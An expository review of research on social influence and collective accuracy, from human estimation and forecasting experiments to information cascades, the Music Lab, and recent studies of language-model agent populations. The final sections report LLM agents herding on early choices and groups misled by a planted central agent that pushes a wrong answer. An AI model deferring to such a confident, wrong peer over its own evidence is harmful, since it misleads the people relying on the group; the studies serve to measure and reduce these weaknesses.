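Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared two network structures. They recruited people online and placed them in groups of 40. In the decentralised network, everyone had four contacts. The centralised network was a star, in which one person was connected to everyone else and the others were connected only to that person. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats, then saw the average answer of their contacts and could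 revise their own answer twice. The screens looked the same in both networks, so the person at the centre had no visible authority. But the average shown to everyone else in the star was that one person's answer.

Across 13 trials of the decentralised network, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with decreases in 12 trials. The spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55. In the star network, the average moved towards the central person's guess, and Becker and colleagues report that group error became more likely to increase. The group's estimate improved when the central person's guess pulled the average towards the truth. The star network's density was about 5%, compared with 10% for the decentralised network, but Golub and Jackson's condition gives no reason to expect that difference to matter.

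With equal influence among members, the average estimate of the decentralised groups should have stayed the same. It probably improved because more accurate people changed their answers less. Suppose Ann gives Ben's answer 10% of the weight when she revises hers, and Ben gives Ann's 50%. If they keep revising this way, Ann ends up with five-sixths of the influence, although each has only one contact. The more accurate people were therefore slightly more central in the network of influence, even though the communication network was equal.

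This doesn't happen reliably. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20. In half of the groups, members repeatedly saw each other's numbers, and in the other half they talked in a chatroom for three minutes. Exchanging numbers improved the group's average in 45 of 100 trials, which is consistent with no effect in either direction. Groups did better when accurate members changed their answers less than inaccurate members did, and worse when the reverse was true.

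The chat groups had no formal centre, but talkative members played a similar role. A group was more likely to improve if its most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the true value. Talkativeness had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05), so the most talkative member was about as likely to be accurate as a member chosen at random.

Let φ be the share of members whose first guess lies on the same side of the group's average as the true answer. A randomly chosen central member should pull the average toward the true answer with probability φ. In the chatrooms, the average improved in 69% of trials when φ was above one half and in 40% when it was below. When people exchanged only numbers, φ made little difference.

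This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised by Lorenz and colleagues' findings because previous work had found that feedback improved accuracy. Their own participants talked by chat, and Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát's reanalysis found that the group average improved in 55% of those trials. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the initial guesses are.

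### A case where fewer links did better

*The kind of group you want to belong to* (Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, 2015) reports two experiments comparing a complete network with a small-world network, which has tight local clusters but only a few steps between any two people. The small-world groups were more accurate. Jönsson and colleagues argue that a suitable structure can make individuals more accurate while preserving enough diversity for the group to benefit.

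*Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context* (Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) describes the small-world condition in more detail. In that condition, 38 students at Lund University, in four groups of 7 to 13, answered ten questions about Swedish statistics whose answers were percentages. They answered each question eight times, and between rounds they saw the latest answers of two to five others.

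Under the averaging rule, the small-world groups should have done slightly worse, because people with more contacts would have had more influence. But the students didn't follow that rule closely. Volzhanin and colleagues compared six rules for predicting a student's next answer, and the most accurate one assumed that the answer wouldn't change. In the first revision, the students changed their answers less than the other five rules predicted. In the second, they changed them more, which suggests that the weight they gave to others changed during the discussion.

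The payments may also have mattered, because the most accurate person in each group won a bonus, and moving towards the group's average was not an obvious way to win. In Zurich, by contrast, students had no reason to try to beat each other. Jönsson and colleagues' result is evidence that density can matter in pooling tasks when people don't simply average. But it comes from comparing two structures and, at least in the condition described above, from very small groups.

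### When a strong centre helps

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, challenge the idea that decentralised influence is always better. In their model, chance decides who is at the centre. The group's final estimate is

ω × (the central person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (the average of all the guesses)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when the central person decides alone. They ask how often the result is closer to the truth than the simple average would be.

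Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 80, and one guesses 1,000. The simple average is 172. Now let ω be one third. Nine times out of ten, someone who guessed 80 is at the centre, and the group's estimate improves to about 141. One time out of ten, the person who guessed 1,000 is at the centre, and the estimate is 448.

The centralised group usually does better, but it occasionally makes very large errors. Its expected squared error is about 13,600, compared with 5,200 for the simple average. If the central member is chosen at random and everyone's guess comes from the same distribution with finite variance, however skewed, centralisation always increases the expected squared error. This is because the centralised group's weighted average has the same expected value as the simple average but varies more. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends on how one measures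 performance.

They also reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and Becker and colleagues. For each of 54 tasks, they calculated whether the first guesses fitted a bell curve better than a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Groups that interacted had larger errors than groups that didn't when the bell curve fitted better, and smaller errors when the log-normal distribution did.

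This is weaker evidence for central leaders than it may appear. Almaatouq and colleagues counted all groups that interacted as centralised, because some members are bound to become more influential than others, and all groups without interaction as decentralised. Their results therefore show that the value of talking depends on the distribution of first guesses, but they don't directly compare a star network with a ring network.

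Skewed guesses are also a reason to use a better kind of average. The median in the example above is 80, which is off by 20. That is a smaller error than the centralised group makes in either case, and using the median doesn't require a central member.

### Platforms where a few accounts get most of the attention

On a platform, the leader in Golub and Jackson's example might be an account that has a huge audience but reads little. Suppose each user gives the account 2% of the weight when revising their beliefs, and its owner gives 5% to all the users combined. The account then has two-sevenths (29%) of the influence on the final belief. Even with millions of users, that belief is only as accurate as the average of about 12 independent guesses. If the users split the same 2% evenly among ten accounts whose owners have independent information and also give users 5%, the equivalent number of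 guesses rises to about 120. The platform could make this change without removing any links.

The ranked Twitter feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues studied moved the other way, but we don't know how that affected anyone's beliefs. The calculation also describes where people end up after many rounds. In the example with one large account, the gap between the users' average belief and the owner's belief takes about ten rounds to halve, and users may have moved on to another topic by then. People in the experiments also held on to their own guesses more than simple averaging predicts.

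In *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania press release, Centola recommends information systems "where everyone's voices can be heard" over rule by opinion leaders. Golub and Jackson allow for an exception when the leaders have much better information than everyone else. Whether a platform meets that exception depends on how accounts become prominent, for example whether its algorithm rewards accuracy or reactions.

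The possible advantage of a strong centre on skewed questions depends even more on this choice. In Almaatouq and colleagues' model, people with wild guesses rarely reach the centre because there are few of them and the central person is chosen at random. If startling claims attract more reactions, engagement-based ranking could put the person who guessed 1,000 at the centre much more often than one time in ten. Almaatouq and colleagues expect centralisation to have larger and more consistent effects when accuracy is correlated with position, but leave this for future work.

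A platform that wanted a good estimate from its users could collect their guesses before showing them anyone else's, then publish the median. This wouldn't remove a bias that most users share. When Lorenz and colleagues asked about the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, the median first guess was 4,000 and the true figure was 9,272, though the mean guess was much further off, at 135,051.

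## Forecasting groups whose links change during discussion

In the estimation experiments above, the researchers decided who could see whose answers, and these links stayed fixed. On a platform, users follow and unfollow accounts, and recommender systems keep suggesting new ones. Such changes could make a group more accurate if they gave more influence to its better-informed members. But those members are hard to identify, particularly in forecasting, where the answer is known only after the discussion ends.

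### Choosing whom to follow

Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, ran two online experiments in which groups of 12 estimated the correlation in a scatter plot in each of 20 rounds. The correlation was a number between 0 and 1 that measured how closely the points followed a straight line. In each round, everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clear plots while others got plots with few points, outliers or a curved pattern. Each person's plots stayed equally clear for ten rounds, and then the researchers changed who got the clearer plots. Nobody knew how clear their own or anyone else's plots were.

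The first experiment had 719 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the answers of the same three group members in every round, and the rest chose up to three members to follow and could change their choice after each round. In each round, all participants first answered alone. Those linked to other members then saw those members' answers and could revise their own.

In the second experiment, with 702 people, everyone except those working alone could choose whom to follow. This time, people saw no scores, only their own, or everyone's after each round, depending on their group. The table shows how much each change reduced error, measured as distance from the truth. The late rounds are 6–10 and 16–20, after people had time to learn whom to follow.

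| Change | Group error, all rounds | Group error, late rounds | Individual error, all rounds | Individual error, late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen links instead of fixed ones | −18% | −40% | −17% | −36% |
| Own scores instead of no scores | −11% (not significant) | −29% | −7% (not significant) | −21% |
| Everyone's scores instead of only one's own | −16% | −29% | −20% | −32% |

Seeing scores helped people pick accurate sources. The correlation between a member's accuracy and their number of followers was 0.62 when people saw everyone's scores, 0.3 when they saw only their own and 0.2 when they saw none. With full feedback, the networks started out even and became more centralised over the rounds. After the reshuffle, they became slightly less centralised while people looked for new sources.

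People became central here because they had been accurate, whereas those at the centre of Becker, Brackbill and Centola's star networks were there by chance.

Relying only on the member with the best record would still have been a mistake. Almaatouq and colleagues ranked members by their record in earlier rounds and averaged only the top members' answers. Error fell as they dropped the weakest members, until about four remained. Dropping more members raised the error again, because there were too few answers left for the errors to cancel out.

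Self-confidence also contributed, because people tended to hold on to their first guess more firmly when it was accurate, as they did in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's decentralised groups. So even someone who was usually the best in the group could benefit from the others in rounds when their own guess was poor. In the first experiment, the members with the best first guesses cut their error by about 7% through interaction. In the second, they cut it by 12% if they saw everyone's scores, but didn't improve if they didn't see them.

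These results depend on conditions that forecasters often lack. Participants got their scores immediately, and a person who did well in one round was likely to do well in the next because the plots they saw stayed equally clear. In accompanying simulations, as the scores became noisier, the network's accuracy gradually fell to that of people working alone. Fast rewiring worked better when the quality of information changed often, and slow rewiring worked better when it changed rarely.

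Feedback played a similar role in a newer experiment with a very different task. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues (2026) had 621 people search a virtual arena for a hidden moving target, alone or in groups of five. Who could see whom changed constantly as people moved and turned. When everyone's current payoff was visible, people in groups scored higher than people alone, whether the target was slow or fast. When payoffs were hidden, groups had no reliable advantage with a slow target and did worse than people alone with a fast one. When people could choose whether to reveal their payoffs at a small cost, the results were in between.

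### Three rules that don't need the answer

In *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked whether an algorithm could improve a group's links when no scores were available. They built on an earlier simulation paper, *Rewiring the Wisdom of the Crowd*. Sixteen people, initially linked in a small-world network, each forecast the probability of an event, then revised their forecasts four times after seeing their contacts' forecasts. Between revisions, one of three rules changed who saw whom.

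Under the mean-extreme rule, if the group's average forecast is below 50%, the three people with the highest forecasts see the lowest forecast. If the average is above 50%, the three people with the lowest forecasts see the highest. This reduces diversity by pulling the outliers on one side toward the rest of the group, and it increases centralisation because three more people see the same person's forecast.

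Suppose the average forecast is 43%, the lowest is 10%, and the three highest are 70%, 80% and 90%. If those three people see only the lowest forecast and give it 26% of the weight, they move to about 54%, 62% and 69%. With everyone else's forecast unchanged, the rule lowers the average to just under 40%, further in the direction the group already leaned. The collective error falls from 0.185 to 0.157 if the event doesn't happen, and rises from 0.325 to 0.365 if it does.

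The polarize rule is meant to preserve diversity. It stops the people with the highest and lowest forecasts from seeing anyone else's, so they have no reason to change their own. It then shows the lowest forecast to the people ranked seventh and eighth from the bottom, and the highest to those ranked ninth and tenth, so the middle of the group sees both extremes. Burton and colleagues report that this rule decreases centralisation, but that holds only for short discussions. If the same two people continued to see no other forecasts while theirs kept reaching everyone else, they would eventually have all the influence, like any source that never revises its answer.

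The scheduling rule pairs each person with a new partner for every conversation, regardless of their forecasts. After the first conversation each person could have information from two people, after the second from four, after the third from eight and after the fourth from all sixteen. No conversation repeats information that either partner has already received.

Scheduling the pairs works perfectly only if both partners move to the midpoint between their forecasts. If each partner instead keeps 74% of the weight on their own forecast, a person's starting forecast makes up 30% of their final one, while the most distant member's makes up less than half a percent. But as long as all members give themselves the same weight, each pair's average stays the same, and so does the group's. Scheduling therefore reduces diversity without giving anyone extra influence. This can preserve a good average,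 but correcting a bad one requires the more accurate partner to move less than the other.

### What the simulations assumed

Burton and colleagues first tried the rules on simulated agents. Each agent started with a 50% belief that a statement was true, then received some evidence and updated its belief using Bayes' rule. During discussion, the agents revised their beliefs using a version of the averaging rule, in which each kept about 74% of the weight on its own belief, and slightly more if it was accurate. The simulations covered nine combinations of evidence quality, with 500 runs of each. In every run, all three rules and a fixed network started from the same beliefs and links.

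When the evidence was very good, the rules made little difference because the agents were already nearly certain of the truth. In the other eight combinations, the mean-extreme and scheduling rules reduced collective error compared with the fixed network. The polarize rule tended to increase it.

The agents knew how reliable their evidence was, which real people often don't, so they could use even misleading evidence. A signal that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, if you know to reverse it. The agents' average belief therefore leaned towards the truth before any discussion, and pushing it further in the same direction usually helped. When Burton and colleagues started the agents at 10% belief in a true statement, the mean-extreme rule often made the groups less accurate. The polarize rule helped more often than before, though only slightly.

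### Ten forecasts in early 2021

For the test with people, Burton and colleagues recruited 704 participants online in January 2021 and divided them into 44 networks of 16, with 11 networks under each rule and 11 with fixed links. All participants forecast the same ten events, including whether the US would rejoin the Paris climate agreement by 8 February and whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on that date. They gave a probability and a short reason, then had four chances to read their contacts' responses and revise their own. The nine most accurate networks earned bonuses, which gave participants a shared interest in accuracy.

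In the preregistered test, the networks' squared errors after discussion did not differ significantly (p = 0.503). The average error was 0.27 with fixed links. It was 0.008 higher under the mean-extreme rule, 0.024 lower under the polarize rule and 0.017 lower under scheduling. A group that answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so none of the conditions did clearly better than that. The spread of forecasts did differ significantly between conditions, which suggests that the rules changed the discussions without detectably affecting accuracy.

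Unlike the simulated networks, these groups hadn't all started from the same forecasts. Burton and colleagues therefore also compared how much each network's error changed during discussion, a test they hadn't registered in advance. Error rose by about 0.02 with fixed links, and the change under the polarize rule was 0.03 lower, a significant difference (p = 0.044). The evidence for a difference between the conditions was stronger when the analysis allowed for some events being harder to forecast than others (p = 0.005). But the difference was no longer significant when they used absolute error (p = 0.204) or square-root error (p = 0.385), which give less weight to large mistakes.

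This is weak support for the polarize rule. Burton and colleagues also ran short of money and recruited fewer than the 1,280 participants they had planned, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of any rule.

If we count a forecast above 50% as a "yes", the networks were right on 228 of 440 forecasts, or 52%. The fixed networks got 56 of 110 right, compared with 55 under the mean-extreme rule, 57 under the polarize rule and 60 under scheduling.

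Overall, the networks were right about as often as coin flips would be, but they agreed with each other far more than if they had guessed at random. All 44 correctly expected the S&P 500 share index to be higher on 8 February than at the end of December, and 41 correctly expected the US to rejoin the Paris agreement. Only 2 were right about whether Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 55% after three weeks in office, and only 3 about whether both Super Bowl teams would score more than 20 points. Changing the links within each network could do little to correct mistakes that nearly all the networks made. Burton and colleagues also suspect that few participants knew anything relevant that the others didn't, which would leave a rewiring rule with little information to spread.

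### Why different rules won on different tasks

Burton and colleagues mainly attribute the gap between simulation and experiment to how the first forecasts were distributed. The simulated agents' beliefs were skewed towards the truth, which suits the mean-extreme rule, but people's first forecasts had little skew in either direction.

New simulations started from real people's guesses on the 54 numerical tasks that Almaatouq and colleagues had reanalysed in 2022, with the guesses rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each task again had 500 runs with matched starting networks.

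| Condition | Tasks on which it was most accurate | Average skewness of those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-extreme | 31 | 9.5 |
| Scheduling | 8 | 3.2 |
| Polarize | 15 | 1.6 |
| Fixed links | 0 | – |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution and large when a few guesses are far above the rest. Suppose most people guess that a city has one or two million inhabitants and one person guesses 50 million. The average then lies in the lower half of the scale, so the mean-extreme rule shows the lowest guess to the three people with the highest guesses, which lowers the guess of 50 million. The polarize rule instead shields the person who guessed 50 million from correction and shows that guess to two people in the middle.

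The mean-extreme rule performed less well than its count of wins suggests. Its average error over all 54 tasks was 0.017, compared with 0.016 for each of the other conditions, including fixed links, so its gains on some tasks must have been about equal to its losses on others. It increased error on tasks with little skew, while the polarize rule increased error on highly skewed tasks.

An organiser can measure skewness before the discussion starts and without knowing the answer, so Burton and colleagues suggest using it to choose a rule. The idea is promising, but it comes from patterns in the same 54 tasks, and they didn't test it on new ones. An organiser also can't tell from skewness whether the typical guess is right. If most people underestimate a quantity and the few high guesses come from informed people, the mean-extreme rule will pull those informed guesses down.

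The mean-extreme and polarize rules both require an algorithm that can read everyone's forecasts, and an organiser with that access could just publish the median of the initial forecasts. Rewiring can improve on that only if people learn from each other's reasons, or if the aim is for the members themselves to hold accurate beliefs. Choosing a way to combine forecasts isn't easy either. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms challenges the predictability* of such methods (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 129 research teams submitted 516 algorithms for aggregating forecasts in four domains over six months.

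### Newer evidence and the case for track records

Nobody appears to have repeated the rewiring experiment with people. The closest recent work is a reanalysis of the scatter-plot experiments, which casts doubt on the averaging rule assumed in the simulations. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) uses nearly 20,000 responses to compare that rule with one in which people favour answers close to other answers. The second rule did better in every condition on the paper's main measure of fit.

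One participant, for instance, guessed 0.14 and saw contacts' guesses of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.75. Averaging these, with double weight on the participant's own guess, predicts a revision to 0.29. The participant instead moved to 0.10, between their own guess and the lowest one they saw. Other participants did behave like averagers. One guessed 0.63, saw 0.14, 0.30 and 0.58, and moved to 0.45, almost exactly as averaging predicts.

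If many people disregard an answer that is far from the others they see, the polarize rule may have less effect than in the simulations, because it shows people in the middle an extreme forecast that is likely to be far from the others. The mean-extreme rule has the same weakness. Denton and colleagues also found that people gave their own guesses the least weight, relative to others', when they could choose their contacts and see everyone's scores. This fits with the idea that people are more willing to listen to others when they can see their records.

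Researchers have begun similar studies of groups of AI agents. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated over 10,000 groups of language models and found that the groups became more accurate over successive rounds on questions with objective answers. It leaves for future work the cases where links change during the discussion or agents choose their own links.

The evidence from people is much stronger for choosing contacts by their track record than for any of the three automatic rules. Almaatouq and colleagues combined free choice with full feedback in both of their experiments, and the two sets of results did not differ significantly. A people recommender could apply this by suggesting accounts that have done well on questions with known answers and showing their record next to their name. It would need enough such questions to tell skill from luck, and the skill would have to carry over to the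 questions people are now discussing. For example, a good record on football scores may be a poor guide to someone's accuracy about vaccines.

Follower counts are a poor substitute for such a record. In the groups that saw no scores, popularity was only weakly related to accuracy, even though people were trying to find good sources and earned money for being right. Almaatouq and colleagues also suspect that people could be discouraged from looking for better sources if their contacts give them a distorted view of the group, for example by making a minority opinion look like the majority's.

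A platform can also keep the links unchanged and change which posts travel along them. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found that people made biased decisions more often when they were part of a network, and that a simple adjustment to the algorithm selecting what they saw reduced the problem. After the rewiring study, Burton took a similar approach with intelligence-based ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes this as a way to make both collective and individual judgments more accurate.

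## Popularity counts and herding in human and AI populations

The simplest recommender is a popularity list, which shows everyone how many earlier people chose each option. Engagement-based ranking is a more elaborate version, since it also uses past reactions to decide how visible each item will be. The rewiring rules for forecasters changed which members saw each other's answers, whereas a popularity list shows each newcomer everyone's earlier choices, but only as totals.

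A popularity count can mislead even if everyone who contributed to it was sensible. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), watching what others do can pool information efficiently, but it can also start an information cascade, in which learning stops completely.

### When to ignore your own marble

A textbook by David Easley and Jon Kleinberg, excerpted on the blog The Noisy Channel (2010), gives a simpler version of Zollman's marble example. An urn is equally likely to hold two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. As before, people draw privately and announce in turn which colour they think is in the majority, but each draws only one marble and puts it back.

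Each red draw doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each blue draw halves them. Ann draws red and announces red, and then Ben does the same. If Ben had drawn blue, the odds would have been even, and we assume he would have announced the colour of his own marble. Cal can therefore work out that both drew red, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of red.

Cal then draws a blue marble. This lowers the odds to 2 to 1, but red is still the better guess, so he announces red. He would have said the same with a red marble, so the fourth person learns nothing from his announcement. She also starts from odds of 4 to 1 and announces red whatever she draws, as does everyone after her.

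If the urn is mostly red, the first two people both draw blue one time in nine and both draw red four times in nine. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore ends up in a wrong cascade 20% of the time, however many people join. If a hundred people showed each other their marbles and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Following the others still makes sense for each person, because someone who relies on a single marble is wrong a third of the time.

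Even a hundred identical guesses are based on only two marbles' worth of evidence. If someone publicly drew three blue marbles, the odds would shift to 2 to 1 in favour of blue and the cascade would reverse.

Cascades can last because a single marble never changes the odds by more than a factor of two. Zollman cites a proof by Smith and Sørensen (2000) that groups eventually reach the right answer if there is always some chance of a private signal strong enough to outweigh any number of contrary guesses. If people drew different numbers of marbles, with no upper limit, someone would eventually draw enough blue ones to contradict the crowd, and the people guessing afterward would know that this guess was based on strong evidence.

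In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people for correctly guessing which of two urns the draws came from. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades.

In the experiments that Zollman reviews, people didn't behave exactly as the theory predicts. Some announced their own draw when they should have followed the others, which gave those behind them new information. But people also failed to realise that they should ignore guesses made late in a cascade. A popularity count encourages this mistake, because the hundredth choice adds as much to the total as the first. Private signals strong enough to break a cascade didn't always do so, which means that strong evidence helps a group only if the person who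 has it acts on it.

### The Music Lab

Herding can make a group's choices unequal (a few options get most of them), unpredictable (similar groups end up with different favourites) or inaccurate (the favourite is wrong). In the urn example, nearly everyone in a large group gives the same answer, two groups facing the same urn settle on different colours 32% of the time, and each group is wrong 20% of the time. If the urn held 99 red marbles and one blue one, groups would be just as unanimous but almost never wrong.

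Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured the first two in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab experiment. On their website, 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

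The 7,149 visitors in the first of two experiments saw the songs in a grid in random order. The 7,192 visitors in the second saw them in a single column, and in the eight worlds this column was sorted by downloads. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the independent group had about 1,400. More than half of the visitors downloaded nothing, so the average song got only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment and 21 in the second. A few early downloads could therefore give a song a visible lead.

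In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and success was less predictable. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. The songs most popular in the independent group never did very badly and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik's book *Bit by Bit* gives the example of "Lockdown", a song that came first in one world but did worse in another.

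Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song gets all the downloads. It rose by 0.15 with counts alone and by 0.31 with the sorted list. With counts alone, a song's popularity in the independent group predicted its later success in a world better than the choices of that world's first 30 visitors did. With the sorted list, those early choices predicted it better.

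Some of the sorted list's effect probably came from the songs' positions. People favoured songs near the top of the column even in the independent group, where the order was random. A popularity ranking gives that advantage to whichever song happens to be most popular.

The experiment didn't measure accuracy, because there is no true answer to which song is best. Salganik and colleagues use "quality" to mean a song's popularity among visitors in the independent group, which depends on their tastes.

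Early leads faded over time. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world, following a method from Arnout van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. From the first half to the second, the correlation between downloads and the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted list. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

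In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking on a similar website used by 12,207 people. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but Hashemi and colleagues note that songs with strong appeal eventually recovered.

### Thirteen populations of language models

Language models increasingly act on each other's output, for example when they rate items for a recommender. An AI system trained on a population's beliefs can create a similar feedback loop when that population receives its answers. To test whether such loops cause herding, Hashemi and colleagues ran 13 models through a version of the Music Lab experiment.

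For each model, Hashemi and colleagues created one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all the models. Each agent was a copy of the model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw the titles in random order with the counts next to them ("weak influence"). In the other eight, they saw the counts and the titles were sorted by count ("strong influence").

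Their main measure of herding is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a song's share of the recommendations in an influence world and q is its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all songs. It is zero when every song's share is the same in both worlds. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world but 90 to 10 in an influence world, the divergence is 0.37.

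Every model diverged significantly from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence, where it was 1.19. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged much less than the others.

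The table shows how closely the songs' popularity matched their independent appeal, and how closely the later choices in each world matched those of the first 30 participants. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
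| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The reasoning models stayed at least as close to their independent preferences as people did to theirs, but their later agents still largely repeated the choices of the first 30. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, later agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents and only 0.12 with independent appeal.

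Under strong influence, the 13 models had an unpredictability of 0.0239, measured as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Making two such worlds match would require moving about 57% of one world's recommendations to other songs, compared with about 7% for two random halves of the independent world. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but three of the reasoning models were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

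However, even without seeing counts, the language models distributed their recommendations more unequally than people did, concentrating them on a few songs. Their average Gini coefficient was 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. This concentration was predictable because copies of a model mostly liked the same songs. Social influence raised the coefficient to 0.71 with counts alone and 0.79 with sorted titles. The increases were smaller than in the human experiments for the reasoning models and larger for the other models.

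The language models also corrected themselves less reliably than people. Under strong influence, the match with independent appeal barely changed, on average, between the first and second halves of the runs. The models might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark, because people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The agents in each world were copies of one model, so a mixed population might behave differently. More capable models herded less, and the researchers expect further progress to reduce herding on simple tasks like this one. Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of 4 reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75.

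The agents' choices became unequal and unpredictable, but they could not be wrong because, as in the Music Lab, there was no true answer. Hashemi and colleagues cite other studies in which models could be wrong. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that peers' wrong answers caused more harmful changes than their right answers caused helpful ones. In a misinformation task with seven agents, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents in denser networks agreed faster but were more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer.

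### What agents could see and what moved them

In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also studied tasks with true answers. They use one table for what each agent could read and another for how much each source influences that agent. The averaging rule normally uses a single table for both, which overstates how much information a group pools if its members take in only part of what reaches them.

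To get from the first table to the second, Liu and colleagues give each source a score, which is the agent's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's prominence in the network. A source's share of influence is then

score^(1/β) / (the sum of score^(1/β) over all sources)

where β is the width of attention. Suppose an agent's three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 1, their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If β is 10, attention is wide and the shares are almost equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%. If β is 0.1, attention is narrow and the first source gets 99.4%.

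If attention is narrow enough and everyone else's top source is the same agent, that agent and its own top source have nearly all the influence. The group's estimate is then about as accurate as one based on two independent guesses, regardless of the group's size. When attention is wide and links are two-way, an agent's influence depends on its number of links, as under the averaging rule. A group can therefore fail Golub and Jackson's condition just because its members' attention is narrow, even if they have access to everyone's views.

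In the experiments, β determined which messages the software put into an agent's prompt. The software listed sources in order of influence until they covered 90% of the total influence, and left out the rest. The experiments therefore test the effect of a feed-like system hiding most messages, not how narrowly language models pay attention by themselves.

In one puzzle, a field team must choose a refuge after a chemical spill. Everyone knows that Maple Lodge is an official safe site. But one agent knows that the road there has been washed out, another that toxic gas is drifting towards Pine Retreat, and a third that Cedar Station has a working radio. A fourth agent with narrow attention saw only the message about the gas and chose Maple Lodge. When its attention was wide, it saw all three clues and correctly chose Cedar Station.

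The table shows how often groups answered such puzzles correctly. In most runs, Liu and colleagues planted a central agent that always argued for the same wrong answer and ignored everyone else.

| Model and condition | Narrow attention | Wide attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong central agent | 9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no planted agent | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong central agent, attention evened out | 58% | 63% |
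| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong central agent | 2% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no planted agent | 55% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong central agent, attention evened out | 38% | 39% |

For Qwen, narrow attention lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points with the planted agent but only 15 without it, so most of the collapse came from the combination of narrow attention and a confident, wrong source at the centre. Adding agents didn't help, as accuracy with narrow attention and the planted agent was 8% in groups of 8 and 5% in groups of 24. Without the planted agent, Llama did worse with wide attention than with narrow, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its weaker reasoning.

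The effect also depended on the task. In a debate task where agents could answer by themselves and no single agent dominated, accuracy rose only from 30% to 37% as attention widened.

To even out attention, Liu and colleagues divided each source's influence by a number that rises when the source gets more than an equal share of the group's attention. This shifts attention to other sources without cutting any links. A recommender could use a similar rule to limit the reach of its most prominent accounts. If some sources are known to be more accurate, the rule can give them larger target shares.

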